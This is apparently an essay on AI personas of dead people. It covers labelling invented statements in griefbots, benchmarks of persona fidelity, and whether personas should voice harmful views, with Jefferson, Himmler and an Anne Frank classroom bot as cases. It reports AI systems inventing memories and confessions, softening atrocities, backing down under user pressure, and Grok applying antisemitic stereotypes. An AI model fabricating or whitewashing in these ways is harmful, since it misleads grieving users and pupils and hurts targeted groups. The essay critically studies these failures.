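Repeating the label is the simplest remedy. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want users to be consistently aware that they are talking to an AI, and the University of Cambridge summary of their paper compares the necessary warnings to those on material that may cause seizures. Some American states already require companion chatbots to repeat that they aren't human. Reminders may help users who are slipping from make-believe into belief, but they have the same limitation as the original label. A user who is told every hour that she is talking to an AI still doesn't know about the scarf, and a warning didn't help the students in Marsh and Fazio's experiment.

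Third-person mode avoids one false impression, since the system never claims to be the dead person. Yet some participants in the study by Manning and colleagues talked to the third-person version as though it were their grandparent. Third-person mode may also make fabrications more convincing. "She loved tulips" sounds like something from a reference book, and users may question it less than a simulated grandmother's chatter.

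Marking each statement as sourced or invented directly addresses the problem Ward describes, and she stresses that the risk depends on how designers build these systems. For instance, a reply could show the grandfather's own phrases in one colour, with a link to the message, and everything else in another. Indirect evidence supports this approach. A general warning had failed to stop students from absorbing errors in a story, but when Marsh and Fazio had students press a key each time they noticed an error, the students absorbed fewer of them, though still some.

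Marking has to be reliable, however. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines that didn't. A griefbot that marked most of its inventions could likewise make the unmarked ones more believable. Systems that only play back recordings avoid this problem, but they can't respond to most of what a mourner would like to say. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* places HereAfter and StoryFile at the playback end of the range of simulations.

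For outsiders, the mark has to be part of the clip itself. Text on every frame of a video is harder to lose than a caption underneath it, though a determined person can still crop it out. Neville could easily have put a line of text on the screen whenever the cloned voice played, but he would have lost the effect he wanted.

A system can also break character when a user sincerely asks whether it is really the person. This suits users who are enjoying the fiction, because it interrupts them only when they want to know. But sincerity can be hard to recognise. "Are you really there, Gran?" might be part of the fiction or a real question from someone who has begun to wonder. A system that guesses wrong will either spoil a comforting conversation or mislead a confused person. Misleading the person is worse, so it makes sense to answer plainly when in doubt.

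No published experiment seems to have compared these remedies among griefbot users. A fairly simple one could have people talk to simulations that do and don't mark their inventions, then ask them a month later which events really happened. Breaking character would help only those who thought to ask, but S17 did wonder, and Doubao could have answered her question truthfully by checking what she had typed. It could have told her that she had never mentioned a scarf and that it had made up the story from the photograph.

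## How accurately can a model speak for someone who has died?

If Doubao had admitted inventing the scarf, S17 might still have wondered whether it was the sort of thing her grandmother would have said. That is a question about fidelity, which is how closely a persona's statements match what the person said, believed or would have said. A persona can be good at one part of this and bad at another, so it helps to test the parts separately. For a persona of Charles Darwin, who died in 1882, they might look like this:

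| Part of fidelity | A faithful Darwin persona | What a researcher can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Writes like Darwin | His letters and books |
| Factual knowledge | Can describe the voyage of the Beagle | His journal, biographies |
| Limits of knowledge | Has never heard of DNA | The dates of later discoveries |
| Values | Hates slavery | What he wrote and did |
| Questions he never faced | Gives his view of gene editing | Nothing |

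Existing tests of role-playing models cover several of these. *ArcANE* (2026) lists benchmarks for traits, factual knowledge, style and consistency, and criticizes them for treating a character as static. Real people change their minds, so a persona based on all of a woman's letters might combine the politics she had at 20 with the religion she had at 70, although she never held both at once.

Researchers can test the first four parts by withholding evidence. For example, they could hide some of a woman's letters from the developer, ask her persona the questions those letters answer, and compare its replies with the letters. They can't test a Darwin persona's views on gene editing this way because Darwin left no letters about it. The question is also ambiguous, since Darwin as he was in 1882, after an afternoon of having genes explained to him, might disagree with a Darwin who had lived through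 the next century of biology. A historian can argue that one answer is more likely but can't verify it.

### Daniel Dennett and his imitation

If the person is still alive, researchers can compare the model's answers with the person's own. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) did this with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died the following year. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers from the model to each question without selecting the best ones. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

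The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to pick out his answers 80% of the time, but the 25 experts did so only 51% of the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

This result was remarkable for a 2020 model, but it shows that experts often couldn't tell the model's answers from Dennett's, not that the model's answers were right. Some matched Dennett's style but misstated his views. Dennett's own answers were an imperfect standard too, since he later wished he had added something to one of them. He had also published far more about his opinions than almost anyone whose family might want a griefbot.

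### Knowing too much

Character-LLM, which Yunfan Shao and colleagues published in 2023, was an early method for fine-tuning a model to play a particular person, such as Beethoven. Another model wrote scenes from the person's life as training material. To prevent anachronisms, the developers included scenes in which the character failed to understand questions about modern things.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested newer models for the same fault. They told a model to play someone like Shakespeare and asked, "Do you know what a smartphone is?" Separately, they asked what he usually did when his smartphone battery died, and offered several answers, including "I cannot answer that question". In 65% of cases, GPT-4o denied knowing about the modern item but still answered the question about using it. GPT-5.5 did so in 4.5% of cases.

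GPT-5.5 did much worse when the questions were about particular modern people and characters. For example, a model speaking as Shakespeare should decline to say who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, to play chess. On such questions, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the person but still answered in 87.8% of cases. The multiple-choice format probably makes models more likely to treat the exercise as a quiz, so the rate might be lower in ordinary conversation.

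Some anachronisms are harder to notice than Shakespeare having a smartphone. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2025) describes an exhibition in Vienna where five models narrated a game about the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in 1936. The models usually named the right killer, but they sometimes introduced people who didn't exist or were already dead. One was the physicist Ernst Mach, who had died in 1916, a date most visitors to an exhibition don't know.

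Another problem is that a griefbot's prompt may contain things the dead person never knew. A family might upload a grandmother's letters and her husband's diary, which she never read. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model uses such material in a character's speech even when the prompt marks it as off limits. Small changes in formatting can determine whether it does.

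### Models trained only on old texts

A more drastic remedy is to train a model from scratch only on texts written up to a certain date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with English texts from 1700 to 1913 and called the result TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on texts from before 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, cites an argument by Ted Underwood and colleagues that neither prompting nor fine-tuning can remove anachronism from a modern model.

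The date limit mostly keeps later information out of these models' answers. Luo and colleagues asked several of the models about historical events, and none gave any correct information about more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. TypewriterLM's answers did include a little correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its training data included later volumes of journals that began before 1913, because the library records listed only the year each series started.

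These models can also give few correct facts about their own period. A model that can't give basic facts about Victorian events is not much use for speaking as a Victorian, even if it has no information about later events. The best version of TypewriterLM could give the right year and some correct detail for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on texts from before 1931, managed 34.5%.

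In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared period models with ordinary ones on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. They left out famous authors and typically asked a model to answer as a kind of writer, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing a passage that suits the context | Matching the style of the date | Resembling authentic human prose |
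|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 22.6 | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 62.7 | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra, whose training data covers the years since 1930, was much better than the period model at writing suitable passages. It still scored below real passages from the period, which would average about 90 on the scale used. Underwood and colleagues noticed that modern models tend to caricature the past, for example by adding "thee" and "thou" to nineteenth-century dialogue where nobody would have said them, or by making women exaggeratedly pious. Claude models did most of the judging, but comparisons by six human readers broadly supported the ranking.

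Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 made its prose sound far more authentic and its passages somewhat more suitable, but made its knowledge slightly worse. Someone who judged the two versions only by how they sounded would therefore prefer the less knowledgeable one.

We should expect style to be easier to copy than opinions, because almost every sentence a person writes is evidence of their style, while very few may be evidence of what they thought about God. The grandfather's forty text messages all show how he wrote to his granddaughter, but they may not mention religion at all. A model could therefore imitate his style perfectly while guessing at his beliefs, and she couldn't tell from the quality of the imitation whether the guess was right.

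### Selfish characters and villains

Values are harder to test than dates, and most researchers have used fictional characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, introduced a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. The model being tested receives a character's profile, a list of traits and a scene to continue. Another model then looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the character and deducts between 1 and 5 points for each lapse. The final score is

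S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total number of points deducted, M is the largest single deduction and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has two lapses, costing 3 and 4 points, therefore scores 1.7.

Models scored an average of 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*. The biggest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. This is worrying for personas of real people who have died, because many of them were selfish, even though few were villains.

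Of the villains' negative traits, models portrayed hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness worst. They often had villains shout instead of scheme. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two devious fantasy rulers trade insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. This seems plausible, but safety training can't be the only cause, because in their results models lost more points on average with loyal paragons (3.43) than with cruel villains (3.33).

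These were 2025 models, and no human scored them, so the exact numbers don't matter much. More importantly, the benchmark supplies an honest list of each character's faults, whereas a griefbot's developer would have to get that list from the family. A developer who wanted a persona to voice someone's worst views might get only a caricature of them, though whether it should voice them is a separate question.

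### Does the persona stand by its beliefs?

A persona can also state a belief correctly and then immediately abandon it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of an era.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 800 true and 800 false statements so that it could estimate whether the model was treating a new statement as true. They then compared two kinds of claim that are false by modern standards. People of the persona's era believed the first kind, for example that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but would have rejected the second kind, which concerned similar topics. If a model playing Darwin really took on his outlook, the probe's score for the aether claim should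 move towards "true", but its scores for the claims he would have rejected should not.

With only a prompt, the larger of the two models, Llama 3.3 70B, identified itself as the right person every time, but the prompt had little effect on what the model internally treated as true. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character had hardly more effect. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, it raised the scores of false beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05. A deeper method, which trained the model on a written account of the character's worldview and then on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised them by about 0.12.

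The researchers also had each persona assert a belief and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The personas defended their era's false beliefs 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% of the time after the deeper training. They weren't just being stubborn, since when a claim was one their era would have rejected, they defended it only 13.5% of the time.

Internal scores may not matter much for fidelity in themselves. An actor can play Aristotle very well without believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect something like plausibility instead of belief. The challenges seem more important, because users argue with chatbots. A student who questions a simulated Darwin about the aether will probably see him back down, often without breaking character, and may conclude that the real Darwin had doubts.

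### What the archive leaves out

Even a model that stayed consistent with everything in its sources would be only as faithful to the person as those sources are. When they are sparse, the model fills the gaps with what is typical, so it is likely to give a man who left forty messages the average opinions of his generation. Underwood and colleagues warn that compressing many documents into one model may flatten the differences between their writers, and they point out that people in 1876 disagreed with one another as much as people do now.

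A model can also misrepresent someone because of what people leave out of its source material or put into it. Cassandra Austen burned many of her sister Jane's letters, and we can't tell from the rest what the burned ones contained. Similarly, the woman who described her grandmother to an AI left out the shameful parts of her grandmother's story. Joaquin Oliver's father supplied some of his son's fiction for the avatar, but a character's opinions may not be the author's.

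Large archives can be one-sided too. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, and people who published books were mostly better educated and richer than their neighbours. *Chronologic* includes a question about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves, and had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay's famous memorandum. An official British report of 1882 credits Macaulay. Both documents are authentic, so a persona of Basu trained mainly on official reports could sound right for the period while contradicting Basu's own view.

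Telling the model whose view is wanted helps. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong context for each question, its score for writing suitable passages fell from 68 to 54. But this works only if the person's view is in the training text or the prompt. A thousand letters from a bishop to his parishioners won't contain the doubts he confided only to his brother. Withholding a hundred of those letters from the model and testing the persona on them wouldn't expose the problem, because they leave out his doubts too.

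## Should a persona repeat the harmful views the person held?

In his book *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Thomas Jefferson wrote that he suspected Black people were inferior to white people. He also enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, according to *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery*, a page by Monticello, the museum at his plantation. A developer building a Jefferson persona therefore has a record of his views on race and must decide whether the persona should repeat them.

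Leaving Jefferson's racist opinions out of the persona falsifies history by making him look better than he was. But a persona that includes them will produce new racist sentences for anyone who asks, in the voice of a man many Americans admire, and will reply to their objections.

### Remorseful Nazis and a forgiving Anne Frank

In most of the documented failures, the persona softened the person's views. In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer, launched Historical Figures Chat, an app that used GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people. Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said the personas all sounded as if they had "hired the same PR consultants". The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* reports that the app's version of Heinrich Himmler, who directed much of the Holocaust, regretted that "my actions went much further than I intended".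 The real Himmler told SS officers in 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. The app's Henry Ford blamed his reputation for antisemitism on "a few isolated incidents", though Ford owned a newspaper that attacked Jews week after week for nearly two years.

Apple's app store listed the app under education, and The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* notes that each conversation began with a warning about accuracy. Users had to pay 500 coins to unlock Hitler. Chadda responded to critics by telling NBC News that he removed any response he detected as racist, sexist or hateful, a reply that NDTV's *AI app faces backlash* repeats. He added that people expect historical figures to be truthful, although real people often aren't. Himmler might well have lied to a stranger, but a pupil learns from the lie only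 if somebody points it out. The filter may also have made the problem worse, because deleting hateful replies leaves a disproportionate number of apologetic ones.

Futurism found the same fault in other personas. An AI version of Andrew Jackson claimed to have "treated everyone fairly", and an AI version of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, denied supporting slavery.

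In *AI and the Holocaust*, a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, Makhortykh (2024) discusses the app's Joseph Goebbels persona, which claimed to have tried to prevent violence against Jews. Makhortykh argues that such impersonations "normalize antisemitic and violent ideologies". He also worries about the historical record, because ChatGPT once invented a campaign of mass murder, the "Holocaust by drowning". Once people know that AI can fabricate evidence, deniers can more easily dismiss genuine testimony as fake. An invented confession by Himmler could therefore do harm even though it admits the crime.

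Softening a persona can also shield people other than its subject from blame. SchoolAI, a Utah company, offered schools a chatbot of Anne Frank, the Jewish girl whose diary describes hiding from the Nazis. The Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann, who called the bot "a kind of grave-robbing", tried it in January 2025, and it avoided telling him who was responsible for her death. Wilkins, in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, quotes the bot's suggestion that "instead of focusing on blame" they should remember the importance of learning from the past.

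The company responded within days. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) admits that the bot had left out the Nazis' role. The staff found nothing in the bot's instructions that directly minimised the Holocaust, and blamed the instructions to keep answers short, stay in character and focus on the theme of the lesson. This explanation is plausible, and it is rather alarming because almost any developer of a classroom persona would write similar instructions. The revised bot gives the place of her death and names the Nazi regime in a bracketed note. It then returns to character and says that, despite the tragedy, she believed in the goodness of people.

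The note corrects the omission, but the next sentence introduces a new problem. Anne Frank wrote her famous line about people being good at heart in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest, and nobody knows whether she still believed it in Bergen-Belsen.

Newer models still soften historical facts, even when they aren't playing a persona. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) compared models' accounts of 500 contested events with factual and revisionist versions. With neutral prompts, 10.6% to 31.6% of the accounts were revisionist, depending on the model, and the main fault was softening or omitting the worst facts. When the researchers explicitly asked for revisionism, the rates rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. Asking a model to play a Holocaust denier is fairly close to asking for revisionism, so a model that is usually bland could still produce propaganda.

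### John Adams and a modern slogan

A producer can add opinions as well as remove them. In 2025 the White House and PragerU, a conservative nonprofit that makes educational videos, opened the Founders Museum, an exhibition about the American Revolution with more than 40 short AI videos. In one of them John Adams, the second president, says that "facts do not care about our feelings". Gizmodo's *Trump's New History Exhibit Features Fake Quotes From AI-Generated Founding Fathers* points out that the captions read "your feelings" instead. That version is the slogan of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. He used it as the title of a 2017 video, which WBUR (2026) played in a programme about PragerU.

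Adams did say something similar. According to the National Park Service, when he defended the British soldiers on trial for the Boston Massacre in 1770, he told the jury that "facts are stubborn things" and that their wishes and passions could not alter them. The video could have used this line. As it is, viewers who know the slogan see Adams taking Shapiro's side in a modern argument, and others may think Adams invented it.

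Marissa Streit, PragerU's chief executive, defended the videos as "careful interpretations" based on letters, speeches and other writings, according to NPR's *'Founders Museum' from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025). She used a different defence for a PragerU cartoon in which Christopher Columbus tells two children that being taken as a slave is better than being killed. She said that having him condemn slavery "would be historically inaccurate" and that PragerU makes clear that slavery is evil.

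She has a point about Columbus, who enslaved people himself. But PragerU didn't apply the same standard to Adams, or to the revolutionary writer Mercy Otis Warren. The historian Karin Wulf told NPR that Warren's AI double speaks about patriotism and liberty much more blandly than Warren did. The real Warren compared America to a restless youth "prematurely emancipated from the authority of a parent". Someone scripted these videos, and accuracy can't explain their choices if they were faithful to Columbus on slavery but not to Warren on America's faults.

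### What victims and descendants stand to lose

Victims and their descendants have reasons to want accuracy. When a simulated Himmler says that things went further than he intended, a deliberate crime starts to sound like an accident. People whose families he murdered have a strong interest in the plain fact that he meant to do it. Pupils also need to learn that intelligent, charming and admired people have held vile opinions. If every bigot they meet in class is apologetic, they will be badly prepared for one who isn't. (On Pitcher's and Boonin's accounts, the false apology might even have harmed Himmler, who would have hated it, but few people will object on his behalf.)

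The same descendants have to live among the people who talk to these personas. A faithful Himmler persona would write new antisemitic propaganda in every conversation, and some evidence suggests that chatbots can change such beliefs. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study in which short, fact-based conversations with a chatbot durably reduced antisemitic beliefs. A Nazi persona might be less effective at increasing those beliefs because it would have to rely on falsehoods, but it would be reckless to assume that it had no effect.

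Makhortykh also quotes advice from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance against role play in which pupils imagine themselves in the Holocaust. Some pupils become excited by the power and "glamour" of the Nazis, and others, especially those with traumatic family histories, become intensely distressed. A pupil who interviews a persona isn't pretending to be anyone, so she is probably less likely to identify with a Nazi, but she could still be distressed.

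Makhortykh wants survivors and their descendants to take part in designing these systems. This seems right, but they won't all agree. JTA's *Experts debate whether AI-generated Holocaust content aids memory or distorts it* describes a 23-second AI clip of Anne Frank smiling and writing in a notebook. The World Jewish Congress released the clip in June 2025, and a survivor's daughter called it "so incredible". Berendsen, in *How TikTok Is Distorting the Memory of the Holocaust*, objects to another AI Anne Frank, who tells viewers that the Nazis murdered her in Auschwitz. Someone could consistently like the first clip and hate the second, since animating a photograph is much less presumptuous than inventing testimony.

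### Describing a view and arguing for it

A system can repeat a harmful view in several senses. Suppose a user asks about Henry Ford's view of Jews. The system can describe the view by explaining that Ford's newspaper blamed Jewish bankers for wars. It can voice the view in character, so that "Ford" says Jewish bankers cause wars. It can argue for the view by answering each of the user's objections with another reason. Or it can apply the view to living people, for instance by agreeing that a banker the user names is part of a conspiracy.

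Nobody can teach this history without describing the view. Voicing it may also show pupils how reasonable a calm bigot sounded to his neighbours. But Ford never heard the user's objections and never met the banker, so a persona that argues for his view or applies it is mostly guessing. Arguing for the view and applying it are also the most dangerous things a persona can do with it, and the hardest to justify as fidelity.

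Arguing for a view tends to require new evidence, which a model can easily make up. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes Polish period models that were prompted with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". One model continued in the style of a demographic analysis and invented the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 for the whole province. A reader who didn't notice the contradiction might have taken it for research.

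In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, gave an example of an AI applying a harmful view. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that it picked out the surname "Steinberg" on an X account and answered questions about it with antisemitic stereotypes. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best "deal with this problem", meaning Jewish people, it recommended Hitler. A persona doesn't need to apply a dead person's harmful views in this way for users to understand that person.

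One objection is that a persona of Ford that can't defend his opinions will seem stupid, whereas Ford persuaded a lot of people. A developer could let the persona give the reasons Ford published, identify them as his, and add no others. This would take careful work, because a user can turn a statement of a view into an argument for it just by asking "Why?"

### A thirteen-year-old asks Jefferson about slavery

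Suppose a thirteen-year-old asks a Jefferson persona, "Was slavery right?" The real Jefferson would not have said yes, since he called slavery a "hideous blot" and spent decades proposing to abolish it gradually. His plan included removing the freed people from the United States, because he thought they and white Americans could not live together in peace. According to Poplar Forest, the museum at one of his plantations, he freed only seven of the people he enslaved.

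In 1814 a young Virginian, Edward Coles, told Jefferson that he planned to take his own slaves out of the state and free them. In his reply, which Cohen (1969) quotes in *Thomas Jefferson and the Problem of Slavery*, Jefferson agreed that "the love of justice and the love of country" both favoured the enslaved, but he left the campaign against slavery to the young. He urged Coles to stay in Virginia and to feed, clothe and protect the people he held, but Coles left and freed them.

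A faithful answer would therefore combine a condemnation of slavery with racism and excuses for delay. Here is how five designs might respond:

| Design | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Full fidelity | "It is a hideous blot, and we must end it by degrees. But I suspect that they are our inferiors, and once free they must live elsewhere." |
| Softened character | "No. It was a terrible wrong, and I am ashamed of my part in it." |
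| Refusal | "I would rather not discuss that. Shall I tell you how I wrote the Declaration of Independence?" |
| In character, with commentary | The full-fidelity answer, followed by "[Jefferson was wrong about race. He enslaved more than 600 people and freed very few.]" |
| Third person, with sources | "No. Jefferson called it a 'hideous blot', but he enslaved more than 600 people and suspected that Black people were inferior." Links lead to his letter and his book. |

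Repeating Jefferson's views faithfully could be cruel. If the girl is Black, an eloquent former president has just told her that she is probably inferior, and she is unlikely to win an argument with him. She would also learn less about Jefferson than one might expect, because a faithful persona would conceal whatever he concealed. For example, he never publicly acknowledged the children most historians now believe he had with Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved.

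The softened character apologises for something Jefferson never apologised for. Khanmigo, the AI tutor made by the educational nonprofit Khan Academy, came close to this in 2023 when a CNN reporter asked its Jefferson character about slavery. Bidarian's *Meet Khan Academy's chatbot tutor* quotes the character as saying that his views were "fraught with contradiction". He had called slavery morally wrong, he said, "yet I was a lifelong slaveholder". The facts are correct, but the judgement is a modern historian's. Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson* has nearly the same words in the third person, "yet he was a lifelong slaveholder". Changing "he" to "I" turns criticism of Jefferson into a confession by him, and a pupil might reasonably conclude that he was admirably frank about his hypocrisy.

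*Khanmigo*, a review by Common Sense Media, which rates products for children, calls such answers "speculations at best" and warns that they could shape young people's views of these figures despite frequent reminders. A persona that quoted only Jefferson's genuine attacks on slavery would soften his views without speculating, and it would also mislead the girl.

If a Thomas Jefferson persona refuses to repeat his racist views, the user doesn't have to read them, but the persona will then discuss liberty with her and refuse to discuss slavery.

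SchoolAI chose to add bracketed commentary, which gives a child both the person's view and a correction. But the character is likely to be more vivid than the commentary, and she may skip it. A short note may state that Jefferson was wrong about race without explaining why, even though the character sounded as if he had reasons. Longer notes would help, but a few of them would turn the conversation into a lecture. There seems to be no experiment on what children remember from such exchanges.

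The third-person answer is the only one that clearly answers what she asked. She may want to know whether slavery was right, and a persona that stays in character can tell her only what Jefferson thought of it. But the third-person answer is duller. Khan Academy's Kristen DiCerbo defends personas on the grounds that talking to one is so different from passively reading Wikipedia.

A pupil can read a person's own words without using a persona. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, describes giving students one paragraph he translated from the wartime diary of a sixteen-year-old Japanese girl. They compare it with other sources to work out what people on the home front knew and how the media influenced them. A thirteen-year-old could do something similar with two sentences from Jefferson, one against slavery and one about race.

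A third-person system can still soften or exaggerate. At the Vienna exhibition about the murder of Moritz Schlick, the models narrated events instead of speaking as the killer. Jahrmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT emphasised the influence of right-wing ideology on him. When they later asked Grok to check the exhibition game's accuracy, it attributed the murder to personal and psychological motives. The girl needs the links partly so that she or her teacher can check the narrator too. If the links are included, the third-person answer seems the best of the five for her.

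### Historians, novelists and museum visitors

A historian may want output that a school should avoid. *Wieszcz-XIX* argues that suppressing its models' antisemitism would make them less useful for research, because the prejudice is part of the language of the period. This is a good argument for leaving prejudice in models of a period's general discourse, but a weaker one for leaving it in personas of particular people, since a historian who wants Goebbels's opinions can read his diaries.

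A user's expertise also makes an AI's mistakes less dangerous. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author. In a later session it gave her a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr. Waddington noticed because she studies Nazi propaganda, and she remarks that such failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool".

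A novelist may need a slaveholder who argues well, because a weak one would make the book worse. Current models may not give her one, because they play villains crudely. But if a model did write a persuasive speech, she could shorten it, have another character answer it, and publish the result as fiction under her own name. The speech is more troubling if she puts the character online to improvise with readers, because she can no longer do any of these things.

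Museums know less about who is asking. A visitor might be a historian, a child or someone whose grandparents were persecuted by the person portrayed. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) argues that museum chatbots can't be trusted to tell the truth, and that making them more reliable may spoil the lifelike conversation that attracts visitors. It proposes presenting them openly as fictional characters who represent the outlooks of a period. A museum could then replace Jefferson with an invented Virginian planter, whose defense of slavery would not be attributed to a real man or carry a president's prestige.

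*Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) suggests giving each opposing side its own chatbot. In a museum about workers, visitors could question social democrats, communists, anarchists and conservatives, and think critically about their claims. This suits a dispute over wages, where each side had a case, but it would be grotesque to pair a Nazi official with a Jewish shopkeeper and invite visitors to weigh their perspectives.

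### Perpetrators nobody should voice

Every first-person design seems to fail for Himmler. A persona that repeats his views faithfully produces propaganda, one that softens them excuses him, and one that adds commentary corrects words that nobody needed to generate. His speeches are already better evidence of what he believed. Users were charged extra to talk to Hitler, which suggests that novelty was a large part of the appeal.

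Defenders can point out that actors play these men. Bruno Ganz played a frighteningly human Hitler in the film *Downfall*, and many people thought they learned something from it. But historians can review a film's fixed script before anyone sees it, and viewers cannot ask Ganz's Hitler what he thinks of a neighbour. A museum that wants to dramatise a perpetrator could likewise record an actor reading the person's documented words.

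A list of forbidden personas needs a principle behind it, or governments and companies will add names that are merely inconvenient. Wickedness alone isn't a good test. Genghis Khan was responsible for enormous massacres, yet a persona of him boasting about them probably wouldn't harm a class. Hitler differs because he has admirers who would welcome new words from him, and because people he tried to kill are still alive, as are their children. Jefferson is a harder case. Many people alive today are descended from people he enslaved, and racists can still use what he wrote, but most of what his admirers value in him has nothing to do with slavery or his racial theories. That is a reason to restrict what his persona does with those theories rather than ban the persona.

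Makhortykh describes an alternative way to present victims' own testimony without inventing speech. Projects such as *Tell me, Inge* play back answers that a Holocaust survivor has recorded. Inge Auerbacher, the survivor in that project, worked on it with her relatives and historians.

### Bigoted and abusive relatives

A griefbot's user usually knows what the dead person thought. For example, a woman whose grandfather complained about immigrants at every family dinner may have since married one. If his griefbot repeats the complaints, it insults her husband, who may be sitting next to her. If it welcomes her husband to the family, it attributes to her grandfather a blessing he never gave.

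The bot could instead avoid the subject. This would be a poor way to teach a child about Jefferson, but families often avoid subjects, and the granddaughter isn't there to learn about immigration. The silence becomes misleading only if she asks what her grandfather would have thought of her marriage. Then the system should drop the character and tell her what his messages contain, and that it can't know whether meeting her husband would have changed his mind.

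Abuse is a harder case. A woman whose father beat her might want to tell him what he did. Some therapists have clients say such things to an empty chair, imagining the parent in it, partly because the client controls what happens. A faithful simulation might deny everything or blame her, which would be new abuse in a voice she already fears. A softened one might apologise so convincingly that she forgives a man who never asked for it, or begins to wonder whether he was so bad. Either might conceivably help if her therapist had planned the session with her, but there seems to be no evidence about this, and she shouldn't have to try it alone.

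A woman whose father beat her may have a brother who remembers a kinder man. If the brother builds a gentle version of their father and posts its messages in the family chat, she will receive affectionate notes in the name of the man who beat her. Relatives who never believed her will also have what looks like evidence for their side, in words that sound like his. Her brother can reasonably keep that version for himself, but she has good grounds for objecting if he shares it.

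## Is writing in a dead author's style the same as speaking as the author?

The brother could instead have written a poem in his father's manner and signed it himself. His sister might have hated it, but nobody in the family would have taken it for a message from their father. Writers have always imitated the dead, and few readers object. But some kinds of imitation do raise the same problems as a griefbot.

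### Five ways to imitate a writer

The pastiches Marcel Proust published in 1919 tell the story of one fraud case as Balzac, Flaubert and others might have told it. A parody imitates a work or its author to make fun of them. Lewis Carroll's "You Are Old, Father William" turns a pious poem by Robert Southey, who had died 22 years earlier, into nonsense. In an authorised continuation, someone adds to a dead writer's work with the rights holder's permission, as Sophie Hannah does in her novels about Agatha Christie's detective Hercule Poirot.

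A forger passes off new work as the author's own. In 1997 a library in Amherst, Massachusetts, paid more than $20,000 for an unknown Emily Dickinson poem, then learned that the forger Mark Hofmann had written it. An impersonator speaks as the author. The actor Hal Holbrook toured for decades as Mark Twain, performing material from Twain's writings. In 1924 the medium Hester Travers Smith published messages supposedly from Oscar Wilde, who had died in 1900, including a condemnation of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which came out in 1922.

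Attribution distinguishes Hofmann from Proust, Carroll and Hannah, who all presented their imitations as their own work. Christie's name is also prominent on Hannah's covers and no doubt helps sell the books, but buyers can see that Hannah wrote them. Intent to deceive is a less useful test than it seems. It explains why Hofmann is worse than Holbrook, but Travers Smith may have sincerely believed that Wilde was talking to her, and anyone who trusted her was still wrong about Wilde. A language model has no intent to deceive either, so a test based on intent would miss most of what can go wrong with one.

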